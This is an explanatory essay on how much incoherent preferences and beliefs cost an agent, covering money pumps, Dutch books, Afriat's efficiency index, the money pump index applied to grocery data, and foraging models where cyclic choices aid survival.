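# How much incoherence costs an agent in realistic environments

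## What is incoherence, and what is it supposed to cost?

Decision theory studies how an agent's beliefs and preferences bear on its choices, and which of them fit together. The orthodox standard of fit is expected utility theory. Under this theory, an agent gives each possible outcome a number, its utility. For each act, it multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results, then picks the act with the highest total. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Staying dry with an umbrella has a utility of 5, staying dry without one 10, and getting wet 0. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5, since the walker stays dry in any weather. Leaving it at home has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the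 walker should take it.

An agent is coherent if its preferences and beliefs satisfy all the axioms of this theory, and incoherent otherwise. The best-known reason to care about incoherence is that someone could lead an incoherent agent through a series of trades or bets that is certain to leave it poorer. How much the agent would lose this way in practice depends on its environment, but the argument can be made without knowing anything about that environment.

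### The axioms

Four axioms on preferences imply expected utility theory, at least for gambles with finitely many outcomes. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) illustrates each axiom with an everyday case of someone violating it.

- Completeness: of any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Someone who cannot rank an apple against an orange, and still cannot after one of them has become slightly worse, has a gap where a preference or an indifference should be.
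- Transitivity: an agent that likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C. A coffee drinker breaks this axiom if she cannot taste one extra lump of sugar, takes the cup with less sugar whenever two cups taste the same, and yet prefers three lumps to one.
- Independence: mixing the same chance of some third outcome into two options does not change which of them the agent prefers. Many people would take $1 million for sure over an even chance of $3 million, but would also take a one-in-three chance of $3 million over a two-in-three chance of $1 million. The later pair is just the earlier pair with a one-in-three chance of nothing mixed into both sides.
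- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is better than B and some other gamble between them is worse. Someone who likes two candy bars better than one, and would accept no risk of sudden death, however tiny, to get the extra bar, breaks it.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that if an agent's preferences satisfy all four conditions, there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the option with the higher expected utility. If the preferences violate even one, no such function exists. Decision theorists call this kind of result a representation theorem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out a simpler one that leaves out gambles. For a finite set of options, numbers that reproduce the agent's ranking exist exactly when the ranking is complete and transitive. No numbers can reproduce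 a cycle, because an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A would need A's number to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's.

Preferences over gambles turn a ranking into a scale. Suppose someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and is indifferent between Bangkok for sure and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If we set Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok must be at 3/4. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as on a thermometer, but the relative distances between the outcomes give information about the agent's preferences.

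If an agent's preferences violate one of the axioms in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, this implies only that no utility function fits them. Showing that the agent loses something as a result takes a separate argument, because the theorem doesn't involve trades, losses or people trying to make a profit.

### Money pumps, dominated choices and Dutch books

For preferences, that argument is the money pump, a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that ends in a sure loss by the agent's own standards. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and would pay 1 unit of money to trade the worse item in any pair for the better one. It starts with A and 10 units of money.

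| Trade offered, at a price of 1 unit | Why the agent accepts | Holds afterwards | Money left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give up A for C | It prefers C to A | C | 9 |
| Give up C for B | It prefers B to C | B | 8 |
| Give up B for A | It prefers A to B | A | 7 |

The agent is back where it began but 3 units poorer, and its preferences allow the same trades to happen again. In Gustafsson's version, the agent is a job candidate in 1955 with three possible contracts: a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 and an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate prefers the higher rank when the difference in pay is $500, but prefers the assistant professorship to the full professorship because it pays $1,000 more. A dean who knows this takes a $20 bribe for each change of contract, so after three changes the candidate has the original offer again and has lost $60. The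 example comes from Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes in 1955, who credited it to Norman Dalkey. Gustafsson reads the example as meant to show that such an agent would regret whatever it chose, and doubts that they meant it as a story about paying for what one could have kept.

The size of the loss depends heavily on some of the example's assumptions. The agent must be willing to pay something for each swap, and one round can cost at most the sum of what it would pay at the three steps. If each preference is worth a cent, the round costs at most three cents. Ruin takes either many rounds or one very large payment, and in both cases the agent's preferences must stay the same as it loses money. Gustafsson assumes this when he constructs a pump that costs the agent over $1,000,000. The agent in the table also judges every trade as if it were the only one it would ever face.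 An agent with foresight could refuse one of the trades, although Gustafsson has other sequences that exploit agents who look ahead.

The ending is bad because the agent has made a dominated choice, meaning that another available choice was better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. The agent holds A with 7 units of money, when it could have had A with 10 by not trading. The loss could equally be in time, effort or anything else the agent would rather keep. A choice can also be dominated without anyone setting out to exploit the agent. For example, a traveller who pays 12 for a ticket while the identical ticket is on sale at the next window for 10 has lost 2.

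A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable to the agent, that together lose money whatever happens. Incoherent beliefs expose an agent to a Dutch book much as incoherent preferences expose it to a money pump. (Economists also use "Dutch book" for money pumps that unfold over time.) 1000-Word Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* (2020) gives a short example. Someone believes to degree 0.5 that it will rain today and to degree 0.6 that it will not. She therefore regards 50 cents as a fair price for a bet that pays $1 if it rains, and 60 cents as fair for one that pays $1 if it doesn't. If she buys both, she pays $1.10 and gets back $1, losing 10 cents whether or not it rains. If her two degrees of belief had added up to less than 1, a bookmaker could have made a sure profit by buying the bets from her instead.

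The general result is the Dutch Book theorem. If a set of betting quotients violates the axioms of probability, some set of bets at those quotients, called a Dutch book, guarantees a loss to one side. A betting quotient is the price of a bet divided by the total at stake, so paying 50 cents for a $1 bet gives a quotient of 0.5. In 1955, R. Sherman Lehman and John Kemeny independently proved the converse, that quotients obeying the axioms do not allow a guaranteed loss, at least if the number and form of the bets are suitably restricted. The technical sense of "coherent" comes from Bruno de Finetti, who used the word in 1937 for degrees of belief that admit no Dutch book.

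As with the pump, the loss grows with the size of the error. In the rain example, it is the stake times the amount by which the two beliefs add up to more than 1. Beliefs that add up to 1.02 would cost 2 cents per dollar staked, or $20 on a $1,000 bet.

### Could be exploited, will be exploited, does worse

People who hear these stories tend to come away with a general sense that incoherence is expensive. That sense mixes up three claims:

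- Exploitability: in some possible situation, the agent would knowingly end up with a sure loss.
- Actual exploitation: somebody will in fact arrange that situation and collect.
- Underperformance: over its life, the agent gets less of what it wants than a coherent agent in its place would.

Money-pump arguments are about exploitability. Gustafsson defines one as an argument that otherwise rational agents who violate some requirement would, "in some possible situation", pay for a thing they could have kept for free, even though they knew beforehand exactly what choices they would face. *Money-Pump Arguments* relies on two premises to conclude that such agents are irrational. The first is that knowingly paying for what you could have kept for free is irrational. The second, which Gustafsson calls the Principle of Preferential Invulnerability, is that if a combination of preferences forces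 an agent into irrationality in any possible situation, then that combination is irrational in every situation. The rationale for the second premise is that agents shouldn't count as rational just because they happen not to meet anyone who would exploit them.

On this view, the odds of ever meeting a money pump are irrelevant. Gustafsson uses the money pump to test the structure of preferences. He does not assume that such situations are likely to arise, and he denies that his argument aims to show that "cyclic preferences are likely to have bad effects". The test can show that preferences are defective even if nobody ever exploits them, but how much harm the defect causes depends on how often the agent meets someone who can exploit it.

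So the argument can succeed without settling whether incoherent agents are actually exploited. The same is true for beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* points out that the "sure loss" in the Dutch Book theorem happens only if someone places the bets and settles them. An incoherent agent may never meet a clever bookmaker, or may decline to bet. It could even profit, because any set of bets that guarantees it a loss will guarantee it a gain if the two sides change places, which the philosopher Alan Hájek calls the "Czech Book". The entry concludes that "the trouble with being incoherent cannot be that it will lead to losses."

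In some settings, incoherence leads to loss much more directly. If an agent has to post odds and accept bets at those odds, and an opponent who wants to win chooses the size and direction of each bet and makes no mistakes, then incoherent odds are ruinous. But an incoherent agent that is free to decline bets can avoid the loss. The loss may also never come if the opponent is less competent, for instance because finding the profitable bets would require very complicated logic. Inferring that an exploitable agent will be exploited therefore requires facts of this sort about the environment. The same is true of the argument, made by some writers on advanced AI, that capable systems will end up coherent because they would otherwise be exploited.

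Underperformance is also distinct from exploitation, and either can occur without the other. An agent that ranks three cities in a cycle may waste a lot of money by moving between them every year, even if the removal firm charges only its ordinary rate. A coherent agent may also do worse than an incoherent one, because coherent beliefs can be inaccurate. Suppose it rains on one day in ten. One forecaster gives rain a probability of 0.9 and no rain 0.1, which is coherent but badly wrong. Another gives rain 0.5 and no rain 0.6, as in the earlier example. Which forecaster does worse depends on the bets they are offered. If a shop sells each of them a $1 bet on rain at the price the buyer thinks fair, the bet is worth 10 cents on average, so the coherent forecaster loses an average of 80 cents and the incoherent one 40. If a bookmaker sells only the bets on rain and no rain together, the coherent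 forecaster breaks even and the incoherent one loses 10 cents.

### Keeping the accounts

If the loss depends on the surroundings, it helps to write down the quantities it depends on. The following is bookkeeping, and nobody has published it as a result:

yearly cost = (cycles offered × chance that the agent accepts every step × loss per cycle) + waste in ordinary choices

The bracketed part covers exploitation, where "cycle" can mean a Dutch book as well as a money pump. The last term covers dominated choices that nobody set up. The total must then be weighed against the time, effort and missed opportunities involved in finding and removing inconsistencies.

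Suppose the agent that loses 3 units per round meets its cycle twice a year and accepts each of the three swaps independently with probability 0.9. It completes the round with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73, so it loses about 4.4 units a year to exploitation. If it also loses 20 units a year to ordinary waste, exploitation accounts for only a small part of its losses, and a safeguard that only stops money pumps is worth buying at 4 units a year but not at 5. If the same agent dealt with the dean every day, it would lose about 800 units a year to exploitation, even though its preferences would be no more cyclic.

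The factors in this multiplication affect one another. A large loss per cycle attracts people who will offer more cycles, and an agent that has been through the pump once may be less likely to accept the next time. An agent that stops partway through a cycle, after one swap, has paid 1 unit for C, which it prefers to A, so by its own preferences it has lost nothing.

Utility would be the natural measure of an agent's losses, but an agent with cyclic preferences has no utility function. Its losses therefore have to be measured in something it consistently wants more of, such as money or time. This works well enough when someone exploits the agent, because we can count what the exploiter takes. Ordinary waste is harder to measure, because we have to compare what the agent did with what a coherent version of it would have done, and there is usually more than one such version. If an agent prefers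 A to B, B to C and C to A, reversing any one of these preferences makes the three consistent. The best option is then A, B or C, depending on which preference is reversed, and the estimate of waste changes with it.

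## How is the size of an inconsistency measured?

An agent with cyclic preferences can lose anything from a cent to a month's pay per cycle, so detecting a cycle isn't enough to measure the inconsistency. Economists who measure this loss have mostly studied shopping, where they can use prices to calculate what else the shopper could have bought with the same money and how much less it would have cost.

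### Finding a cycle in a shopping record

If a shopper buys one basket of goods when another would have cost the same or less, economists say she has revealed a preference for the basket she bought, meaning that she likes it at least as much as the other. If the other basket was cheaper, the revealed preference is strict, because she could have bought it and had money left for something else she wanted.

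The generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, rules out cycles of revealed preferences. Write p₁·x₂ for the cost of basket x₂ at the prices the shopper faced when she bought basket x₁. Her purchases violate GARP if they contain a sequence x₁, x₂, …, xₙ for which

p₁·x₁ ≥ p₁·x₂, p₂·x₂ ≥ p₂·x₃, …, pₙ·xₙ ≥ pₙ·x₁

and at least one of these inequalities is strict. GARP allows a cycle made up entirely of ties, since the shopper may simply be indifferent. In 1967 the economist S. N. Afriat proved that purchases satisfy GARP exactly when some utility function could explain all of them.

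A shopper who buys only apples and pears might buy mostly apples in the week when apples are expensive and mostly pears in the week when pears are expensive.

| Prices | Cost of 4 apples and 1 pear | Cost of 1 apple and 4 pears | What she buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1: apples 2, pears 1 | 9 | 6 | 4 apples and 1 pear |
| Week 2: apples 1, pears 2 | 6 | 9 | 1 apple and 4 pears |

Each week she pays 9 for one basket when she could buy the other for 6. She reveals a strict preference for the apple basket in week 1 and for the pear basket in week 2, so no utility function fits both purchases.

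### Two ways to turn the cycle into a number

Afriat's efficiency index, which he proposed in the early 1970s, measures how much slack we have to allow the shopper before her cycles disappear. For a number e between 0 and 1, we count basket x₁ as revealed preferred to x₂ only if e × p₁·x₁ ≥ p₁·x₂. The index is the highest e at which the remaining comparisons satisfy GARP. At e = 0.9, the 9 the shopper spent counts as 8.1, which is still more than the 6 the other basket would have cost, so the cycle remains. It disappears once 9e falls to 6, so her index is 2/3. A shopper who satisfies GARP scores 1.

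Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, proposed measuring the violation by the money that someone could extract through it. They imagine a trader who knows what the shopper will buy and does the opposite. In week 1 he sells her the apple basket for 9 and buys a pear basket for 6. In week 2 he sells her the pear basket for 9 and buys an apple basket for 6. He needs one apple basket in stock to begin with, and he has one again at the end, along with a profit of 6. In general, the money pump cost of a cycle is

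(p₁·x₁ − p₁·x₂) + (p₂·x₂ − p₂·x₃) + … + (pₙ·xₙ − pₙ·x₁)

and the money pump index is this cost divided by what the shopper spent on the purchases in the cycle, p₁·x₁ + p₂·x₂ + … + pₙ·xₙ. For the fruit shopper, the index is 6/18, or 33%.

In some pumps, an agent pays for a series of swaps and ends up with what it started with. In this one, the fruit shopper pays 18 over the two weeks and gets the same fruit whether or not the trader exists. The 6 is what she would have saved by buying each basket in the other week.

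### What an efficiency index of 0.8 means

Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*, call Afriat's index by far the most widely used measure of its kind. Economists commonly read the gap between the index and 1 as the share of income the consumer wastes. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026), which uses the index to measure how far people's choices depart from expected utility theory, says more carefully that a subject wastes "up to" that fraction of each budget.

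*On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index* (Echenique, 2021) argues that the index doesn't measure the share of income a consumer wasted, which is how it is commonly read. To say that someone wasted 20% of her income, we need something she could have achieved with 20% less. That can't be her utility, because no utility function fits her choices. It could be the baskets she bought, but then the amount wasted depends on the prices we assume she could have paid. In Echenique's example, a consumer spends 1 on each of two baskets and has an efficiency index of 0.8. If she had bought both baskets at the second set of prices, she would have paid 1.8 and saved 10%. If she had bought each basket at the other's prices, she would have paid 1.3 and saved 35%, which is also her money pump index. For the fruit shopper, both indices imply a loss of a third, but only because her two gaps of 3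 are equal.

An index of 0.8 implies only that, whatever utility function we attribute to the consumer, there is at least one purchase where she could have done as well for about 20% less. The other purchases may have been fine. If the fruit shopper prefers the apple basket, week 1 was no mistake, but in week 2 she paid 9 for the basket she likes less when the apple basket cost 6. She overpaid by at least 3 that week, which is a third of the week's spending but only a sixth of the total.

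The index also contains little information about how often someone is inconsistent. Echenique describes two shoppers, Alice and Bob, who both switch between the same two sets of tastes. Alice follows one set in nine periods out of ten and Bob alternates, yet both score 0.8. There is no principled score below which a person counts as irrational. Hal Varian, who developed many of these methods, suggested a cutoff of 0.95 for "sentimental reasons", because statisticians are used to the number.

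### How the two indices can disagree

Afriat's index breaks a cycle at its weakest link, the comparison that takes the least slack to remove. Once that link has gone, the sizes of the other gaps make no difference to the index. The money pump index adds up all the gaps. Echenique and colleagues constructed a cycle of three purchases that shows how far apart this can drive them. The construction depends on a small number δ:

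- At prices (1/δ, δ), the consumer buys (δ², 0).
- At prices (δ, 1/δ), she buys δ²/(1+δ²) of each good.
- At prices (1, 1), she buys (1, 0).

With δ = 0.1, the costs are as follows.

| Purchase | What she paid | Cost of the next basket in the cycle | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Two of the three comparisons are exact ties, so any slack, however small, removes them and breaks the cycle. The efficiency index is therefore 1, the same as for a perfectly consistent shopper. But the trader could make 0.99 on total spending of 1.20, which gives a money pump index of 82.5%. For any δ, the money pump index is (1 − δ²)/(1 + 2δ), which approaches 100% as δ shrinks toward 0, while the efficiency index stays at 1.

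The two measures also disagree in real data, though less than in this artificial example. In the grocery purchases that Echenique and colleagues studied, the correlation between the money pump index and the shortfall in the efficiency index was 0.78 for cycles of two purchases, 0.63 for three and 0.52 for four.

### Two years of groceries

The data came from supermarket checkouts and cover 103,345 transactions by 494 households at four stores in a large Midwestern US city between June 1991 and June 1993. Echenique and colleagues used only food purchases, reasoning that food spending changes little when income changes. They combined package sizes of the same brand and added up each household's purchases over four-week periods, so that stocking up would matter less. This gave 26 baskets per household, which allow about 4 × 10²⁵ possible cycles, so they searched only for cycles of two, three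 or four baskets.

Of the households studied, 396 (80%) violated GARP, and all but one of these had a cycle of just two baskets. The violations were mostly small. The average money pump index was about 6%, or $12.80 of the average $213 spent on food each month, and only a handful of households had a typical violation above 10%. The average shortfall on the efficiency index was smaller still, at 2 to 3%.

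The 6% applies only to the months that make up a violation. An inconsistent household had, on average, about three inconsistent pairs of months out of a possible 325. If those pairs covered six different months, and each month was worth $12.80 to a trader, he could have made about $77 over two years. The household would have spent around $5,500 on food in that time, so the $77 would have been about 1.4% of its food budget, much less than 6%. This is a rough calculation from averages.

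Echenique and colleagues say that the trader is fictional, and they take no position on whether real traders would exploit such shoppers. The index therefore doesn't record money that any household lost to an exploiter. To collect the money, the trader would have had to foresee each household's purchases, buy groceries at the prices of a different month, store them and deliver them, all at no cost. This makes the index an upper-end estimate of one kind of loss.

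Some of the violations may only reflect errors in the recorded prices. The data contain shelf prices, but 14% of transactions took place at some other price, mainly because of coupons. Echenique and colleagues tested whether such errors could produce violations of the observed size in a consistent household. They assumed that the errors follow a normal distribution, and that an extra dollar is worth the same to the household at each purchase in the cycle. Under these assumptions, a consistent household's measured pump cost is at most the amount the errors contribute, because its true prices can only lower the measured cost. The test rejects consistency if errors alone would produce a cost that large less than 5% of the time. With the size of the errors set to the spread of coupon discounts, about 1.1 cents per unit, no violation was large enough to reject consistency.

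This is weaker evidence for consistency than it sounds. The test treats the effect of the true prices as zero, although it can be negative, so it rejects consistency less often than it should. Echenique and colleagues partly answer this by showing that they would have to assume errors only a fifth as large to reject consistency for even 5% of the violations. But failing to reject consistency only means that errors could explain the violations, and the households may still have been inconsistent.

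The data also made inconsistent shoppers hard to detect. When Echenique and colleagues simulated households that divided their spending among the goods at random, only three or four of the 494 violated GARP, far fewer than among the real households. They take this as a reason to distrust random choice as a benchmark, since random behaviour can look very much like rational behaviour.

They also looked for a sign that changing tastes caused the violations. People buy more ice cream in summer, so if their preferences changed with the seasons, comparisons between summer and winter should produce larger violations. But the average index was lower between summer and winter (1.5%) than between winter and spring (2.2%).

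Echenique and colleagues report more severe violations among older, poorer, less educated or smaller households, but their regressions support only the findings on income and household size. With all the variables included, households with incomes above $20,000 had significantly smaller violations than poorer ones. Larger families (more than four people) also had significantly smaller violations. The differences by age and education were not statistically significant. The link with income doesn't establish whether low income leads to larger violations or the reverse.

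### What the extractable amount measures

A household in this study can have several violations, and its score is their average. Lanier, Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Money Pumps and Bounded Rationality*, show that an average can rise even when a shopper's choices become more consistent. In their example, a shopper makes three purchases that contain four cycles, worth 2, 1, 2 and 1 to the trader, for an average of 1.5. A slight change to the third purchase removes the two cycles worth 1 and raises the average to 2.

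They propose measuring an inconsistency by the most a trader could extract with the best strategy. In this example, that is 2 both before and after the change. The best strategy may combine several cycles. In another of their examples, the most valuable single cycle is worth 5, but the trader would instead choose two separate cycles worth 4 each.

The trader's best strategy can extract money even from a shopper who has made no mistake. Suppose a shopper buys one unit each of two goods when both cost 1, and two units of each when both cost 2. A trader who does the opposite, buying two of each at 1 and one of each at 2, loses 2 in the first period and gains 4 in the second. But the goods might be festive food, which people want more of in the festive season even though it costs more then. The purchases satisfy GARP, so a single utility function can explain them. Lanier and colleagues therefore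 also define a constrained pump, in which the trader may not lose money in any round. He can then extract money if and only if the shopper violates GARP.

The main theorems of Lanier and colleagues relate the trader's profit to the shopper's overspending. Suppose she cares about the sum of her utilities over all the periods, with the same utility function in each. For any such function, her overspending is the difference between what she spent and the cost of the cheapest purchases that would have given her the same total utility. They prove that the smallest overspending, across all possible utility functions, equals the most that a trader could extract. The same holds for the constrained pump if the alternative purchases may not cost more in any period than she actually spent.

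For the fruit shopper, this amount is 6. The earlier figure of 3 covered week 2 alone, but if only her total over both weeks matters, she can swap the two baskets and save 3 in each week. She has wasted this money even if no trader turns up.

Under the theorem's assumptions, the extractable amount is a lower bound on waste. The shopper's actual utility function could imply much more overspending than the one that best fits her choices. Someone who buys the same overpriced and unpleasant coffee every week, at unchanging prices, satisfies GARP, so the trader can extract nothing from her, however much better off she would be with a different brand. The money pump index can therefore greatly understate how much better a person could have done, even though it probably overstates what exploiters would take.

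### Choices without prices

These measures need prices, which many choices don't have. In *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare*, Apesteguia and Ballester propose a measure that needs only a record of the options available and the one chosen. For a given ranking of the options, they count how many available options rank above the one the person picked in each choice, weight that count by how often the choice occurs, and add up the results. The swaps index is the smallest total that any ranking produces, and the ranking that produces it serves as the best guess at what the person really prefers.

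Suppose someone chooses from every combination of coffee, tea and water equally often, and ranks coffee above tea and tea above water. She follows this ranking in all but one of a hundred choices, and in that one all three drinks are on offer. If she picks tea, she passes over one better option and her swaps index is 0.01, while if she picks water, she passes over two and it is 0.02. Afriat's index can rank these two mistakes the other way round, because it depends on the options' prices, which need not follow her preferences. The weakness of the swaps index is that it counts every step in the ranking the same, whether the better option was slightly or vastly better.

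### Measuring incoherent beliefs

Probabilities that don't add up raise a similar problem of scale. An incoherent bookmaker loses twice as much if the gambler doubles every bet, though the bookmaker's beliefs are no worse. *Measures of incoherence* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 2002) therefore divides the guaranteed loss by the size of the bets. The rate of incoherence is the highest ratio the gambler can achieve by choosing how much to bet on each event.

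In their example, a bookmaker will pay 60 cents for a $1 bet on some event and 60 cents for a $1 bet against it. If he buys both, he is certain to lose 20 cents. The rate of incoherence is 0.1 if we divide this loss by the $2 at stake in the two bets together, or 0.2 if we divide it by the larger of the two stakes, which is $1.

Schervish and colleagues also consider measuring a bet by the most the bookmaker could lose on it, or the most the gambler could lose. Here those amounts are 60 cents and 40 cents per bet. Under their definitions, the same pair of beliefs can have a rate anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5, so two rates are comparable only if they are based on the same measure of size.

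As with shopping cycles, the gambler may get a higher rate by exploiting only part of the inconsistency. Suppose the bookmaker will pay 10, 80 and 70 cents for $1 bets on three events, exactly one of which will happen. By selling him all three bets, the gambler guarantees a profit of 60 cents on stakes of $3, a rate of 0.2. By selling only the last two, he guarantees 50 cents on stakes of $2, a rate of 0.25.

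The same method applies to people who never quote odds. Many statisticians test hypotheses at a fixed 5% level, so they accept a 5% chance of rejecting a true hypothesis, however precise their data are. Schervish and colleagues work through a case with two simple hypotheses. When the standard deviation of the measurement is 1, the 5% test is the best choice only for someone who gives the tested hypothesis a probability of about 0.76. When it is 2, that probability is about 0.67. A statistician who uses the 5% test in both situations treats the same hypothesis as having two different probabilities, and someone could exploit the difference. The highest rate of sure loss in this case is about 8% of the most that the statistician could lose on the bets. To collect it, a gambler would have to find a statistician willing to bet on these preferences, and Schervish and colleagues note that classical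 statisticians are not.

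## When is apparent inconsistency not a mistake?

Every index of inconsistency compares recorded choices. If the record omits something the chooser cares about, two different options can look identical, and a sensible series of choices can look like a cycle. The clearest example is a biological model of an animal whose only aim is to stay alive.

### A cycle that keeps an animal alive

Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007), in *Violations of transitivity under fitness maximization*, modelled an animal that uses one unit of energy per period, can store at most 40 units, and starves if its reserves run out. In each period it forages in one of the available patches, and when it finds food it gets 1, 2 or 3 units, with probabilities of 0.25, 0.50 and 0.25. The last column of the table is calculated from these figures.

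| Patch | Chance of finding food | Chance that a predator kills it | Average change in reserves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.00001 | +0.1 |
| C | 0.75 | 0.00001 | +0.5 |

Houston and colleagues worked out which patch the animal should choose, at each level of reserves, when only two of the three are available:

- Between A and B, it should choose B at reserves up to 38 and A above that.
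- Between B and C, it should always choose C.
- Between A and C, it should choose C at reserves up to 14 and A above that.

So at any level from 15 to 38, the animal is most likely to survive if it chooses B over A, C over B, and A over C, even though these choices form a cycle.

C is better than B because it has more food and the same predators. The other two choices are between A and either B or C. A is safe, but reserves there don't grow on average, so an animal that never left would eventually starve in a run of bad luck. How long it can safely stay in A depends on how quickly it could rebuild its reserves in the other option.

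A rough calculation from these parameters, ignoring predators and the cap on reserves, shows how different the two fallbacks are. Let r be the chance that an animal that stays in C for good ever ends up one unit below its current reserves. In the next period, it finds nothing and loses a unit with probability 0.25. Otherwise its reserves stay level, rise by one or rise by two, and it then has to lose one, two or three units to end up one below where it started. This gives

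r = 0.25 + 0.1875r + 0.375r² + 0.1875r³

and the relevant solution is r ≈ 0.39. Reserves never fall by more than one unit at a time, so an animal with n units starves with probability rⁿ. For B, the same method gives r ≈ 0.85. An animal that has 14 units and moves to C for good therefore has about a two in a million chance of ever starving, which is less than the risk from predators in a single period. If it moves to B instead, the chance is about 10%. Even at 38 units it is about 0.2%.

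With C available, the animal can therefore stay in the safety of A until its reserves are fairly low. With only B available, it has to start rebuilding them almost as soon as they drop below the maximum. Houston and colleagues describe the unchosen patch as insurance against a run of bad luck.

### One goal behind the cycle

Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, in *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, use this model to argue that coherence can't be a universal standard of rational behaviour. They point out that the transitivity requirement leaves out an animal's energy reserves, and that an animal shouldn't die for the sake of satisfying it.

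The usual reply is that the animal consistently pursues survival and we have misdescribed its options. The description has to include what the animal can do later as well as its current reserves, because the cycle occurs at a single reserve level, such as 20 units. "A today, with C to fall back on" and "A today, with only B to fall back on" are different options with different chances of survival. The animal always picks the option with the higher chance, so its preferences among the redescribed options can't form a cycle.

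This reply does more than change labels, because it implies that a trader would have trouble pumping the animal. Suppose he controls access to the patches and the animal has reserves of 20 units. If he sells permanent access to a single patch, the animal ranks C above B and B above A, so it takes C and keeps it. If he offers a new swap every period, all three patches remain available in the long run, and the animal goes to A until its reserves fall to 14. It cycles only if he deceives it about what will be available later.

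But the reply applies only to an animal that takes its future options into account. A real animal might follow a fixed rule, such as "choose B over A", that evolved where those two patches were the only ones. If C became available every other day, the rule would expose the animal to predators for no good reason. That would be a real mistake, though a small one, because it adds a risk of only one in 100,000 per period.

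The added risk of making the animal's choices transitive also depends on which choice it changes. Taking C over A at every level from 15 to 38 would make its choices there transitive and add a risk of at most one in 100,000 per period, or about 1% over a thousand periods. Taking A over B instead, and moving to B only at 14 units, would also make its choices transitive, but the animal would then have at least a 10% chance of starving. The remark by Arkes and colleagues about death is fair for the second change but exaggerated for the first.

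This kind of result can also arise without changing reserves. The University of Bristol's *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection* describes a later model by McNamara, Pete Trimmer and Houston, in which options differ in how long they take. The article compares the animal to a small property developer who renovates one house at a time. Suppose house A would earn her 20,000 in three months and house B would earn her 50,000 in nine months. If nothing else is for sale, she should buy B. But if she expects a house C to come up in three months that would earn 60,000 in six months, she should buy A and then C, which earns 80,000 over the same nine months. The prospect of C reverses her choice between A and B, even though her only goal is to make money.

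### The last apple

The economist Amartya Sen gave an example in which the missing detail is social. In the version told by Arkes and colleagues, a fruit basket reaches a dinner guest, Mr. Polite, with one apple left in it. He takes nothing, because taking the last apple would be rude. If there had been two apples, he would have taken one.

Mr. Polite takes an apple when there are two, and nothing when there is only one. His choices don't form a cycle, but they break the related rule that removing an option you didn't choose shouldn't change your choice. The inconsistency disappears if we distinguish "an apple" from "the last apple". He prefers taking an apple and leaving one for others to taking nothing, and he prefers taking nothing to taking the last apple.

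Sen concluded that we can't tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's goals, values or norms. Arkes and colleagues add that Mr. Polite may be following a consistent strategy, such as taking the last item only when everyone else has had one. An observer who sees only the choices can't distinguish this strategy from fickleness.

### When redescription explains too much

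This defence can excuse any inconsistency. If someone prefers coffee to tea, tea to water and water to coffee, and pays for each swap, we could still say that coffee chosen over tea is a different option from coffee turned down for water. But if we divide options this finely, no choices could violate transitivity.

We can limit the defence by asking whether the new description predicts anything besides the choices it was invented to explain. The foraging model also predicts that the cycle disappears above 38 units and below 15, and that the animal never goes to B when all three patches are available. If Mr. Polite's motive is manners, he should take the last apple when he is alone. The claim that there are two kinds of coffee makes no further prediction.

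A 1992 experiment by Gigerenzer and Klaus Hug, summarised by Arkes and colleagues, is an example of a successful prediction, though it concerned logic rather than preferences. Participants read a rule that promised a weekday off to any employee who worked at the weekend, then chose which of four cards to turn over to see whether anyone had broken it. Logically, the cards to check are "worked on the weekend" and "did not get a day off", whoever is checking. Of the participants who took the role of an employee, 75% chose these two. But most of those in the role of the employer chose "did not work on the weekend" and "did get a day off", a combination that only 2% of the "employees" picked.

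The employers made an error by the standard of logic, but they picked the right cards if they were trying to find out whether someone was cheating them. This explanation is better supported than an excuse made up afterwards would be, because it implies that people's choices should change with their role, and they did.

Veit (2024) argues in *What to make of intransitive preferences?* that no single true theory of rationality determines whether transitivity holds, and that its role in a model should depend on the model's purpose. When the purpose is to estimate losses, this suggests treating two options as different only if the agent would give something up to have one instead of the other. Mr. Polite would give up an apple to avoid taking the last one. The coffee drinker would probably pay nothing to exchange a cup of coffee for an identical cup with a different history. If she would pay,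 she has an unusual taste and is paying to satisfy it, so we can't call the payments a loss by her own standards.

### False violations in the data

Researchers who work from records often can't ask these questions. The fruit shopper, for example, bought mostly apples one week and mostly pears the next, and could have saved 6 by swapping the two baskets. Several ordinary facts could explain this record.

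Her needs might have changed in the second week. If she had a guest who was allergic to apples, the cheap apple basket would have been no use to her. Or the apples might have been cheap that week because they were bruised. If the data put all apples in one category, the basket she passed up looks the same as the one she bought a week earlier, even though she could tell them apart. In either case, she did not waste the 6 she seemingly could have saved.

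The record might also combine two people's choices. Suppose one partner loves apples and shopped in the first week, and the other loves pears and shopped in the second. Neither is inconsistent, even though their combined record contains a violation. But if they don't mind who gets their favourite fruit first, the household still wasted money, because they could have saved the full 6 by swapping weeks.

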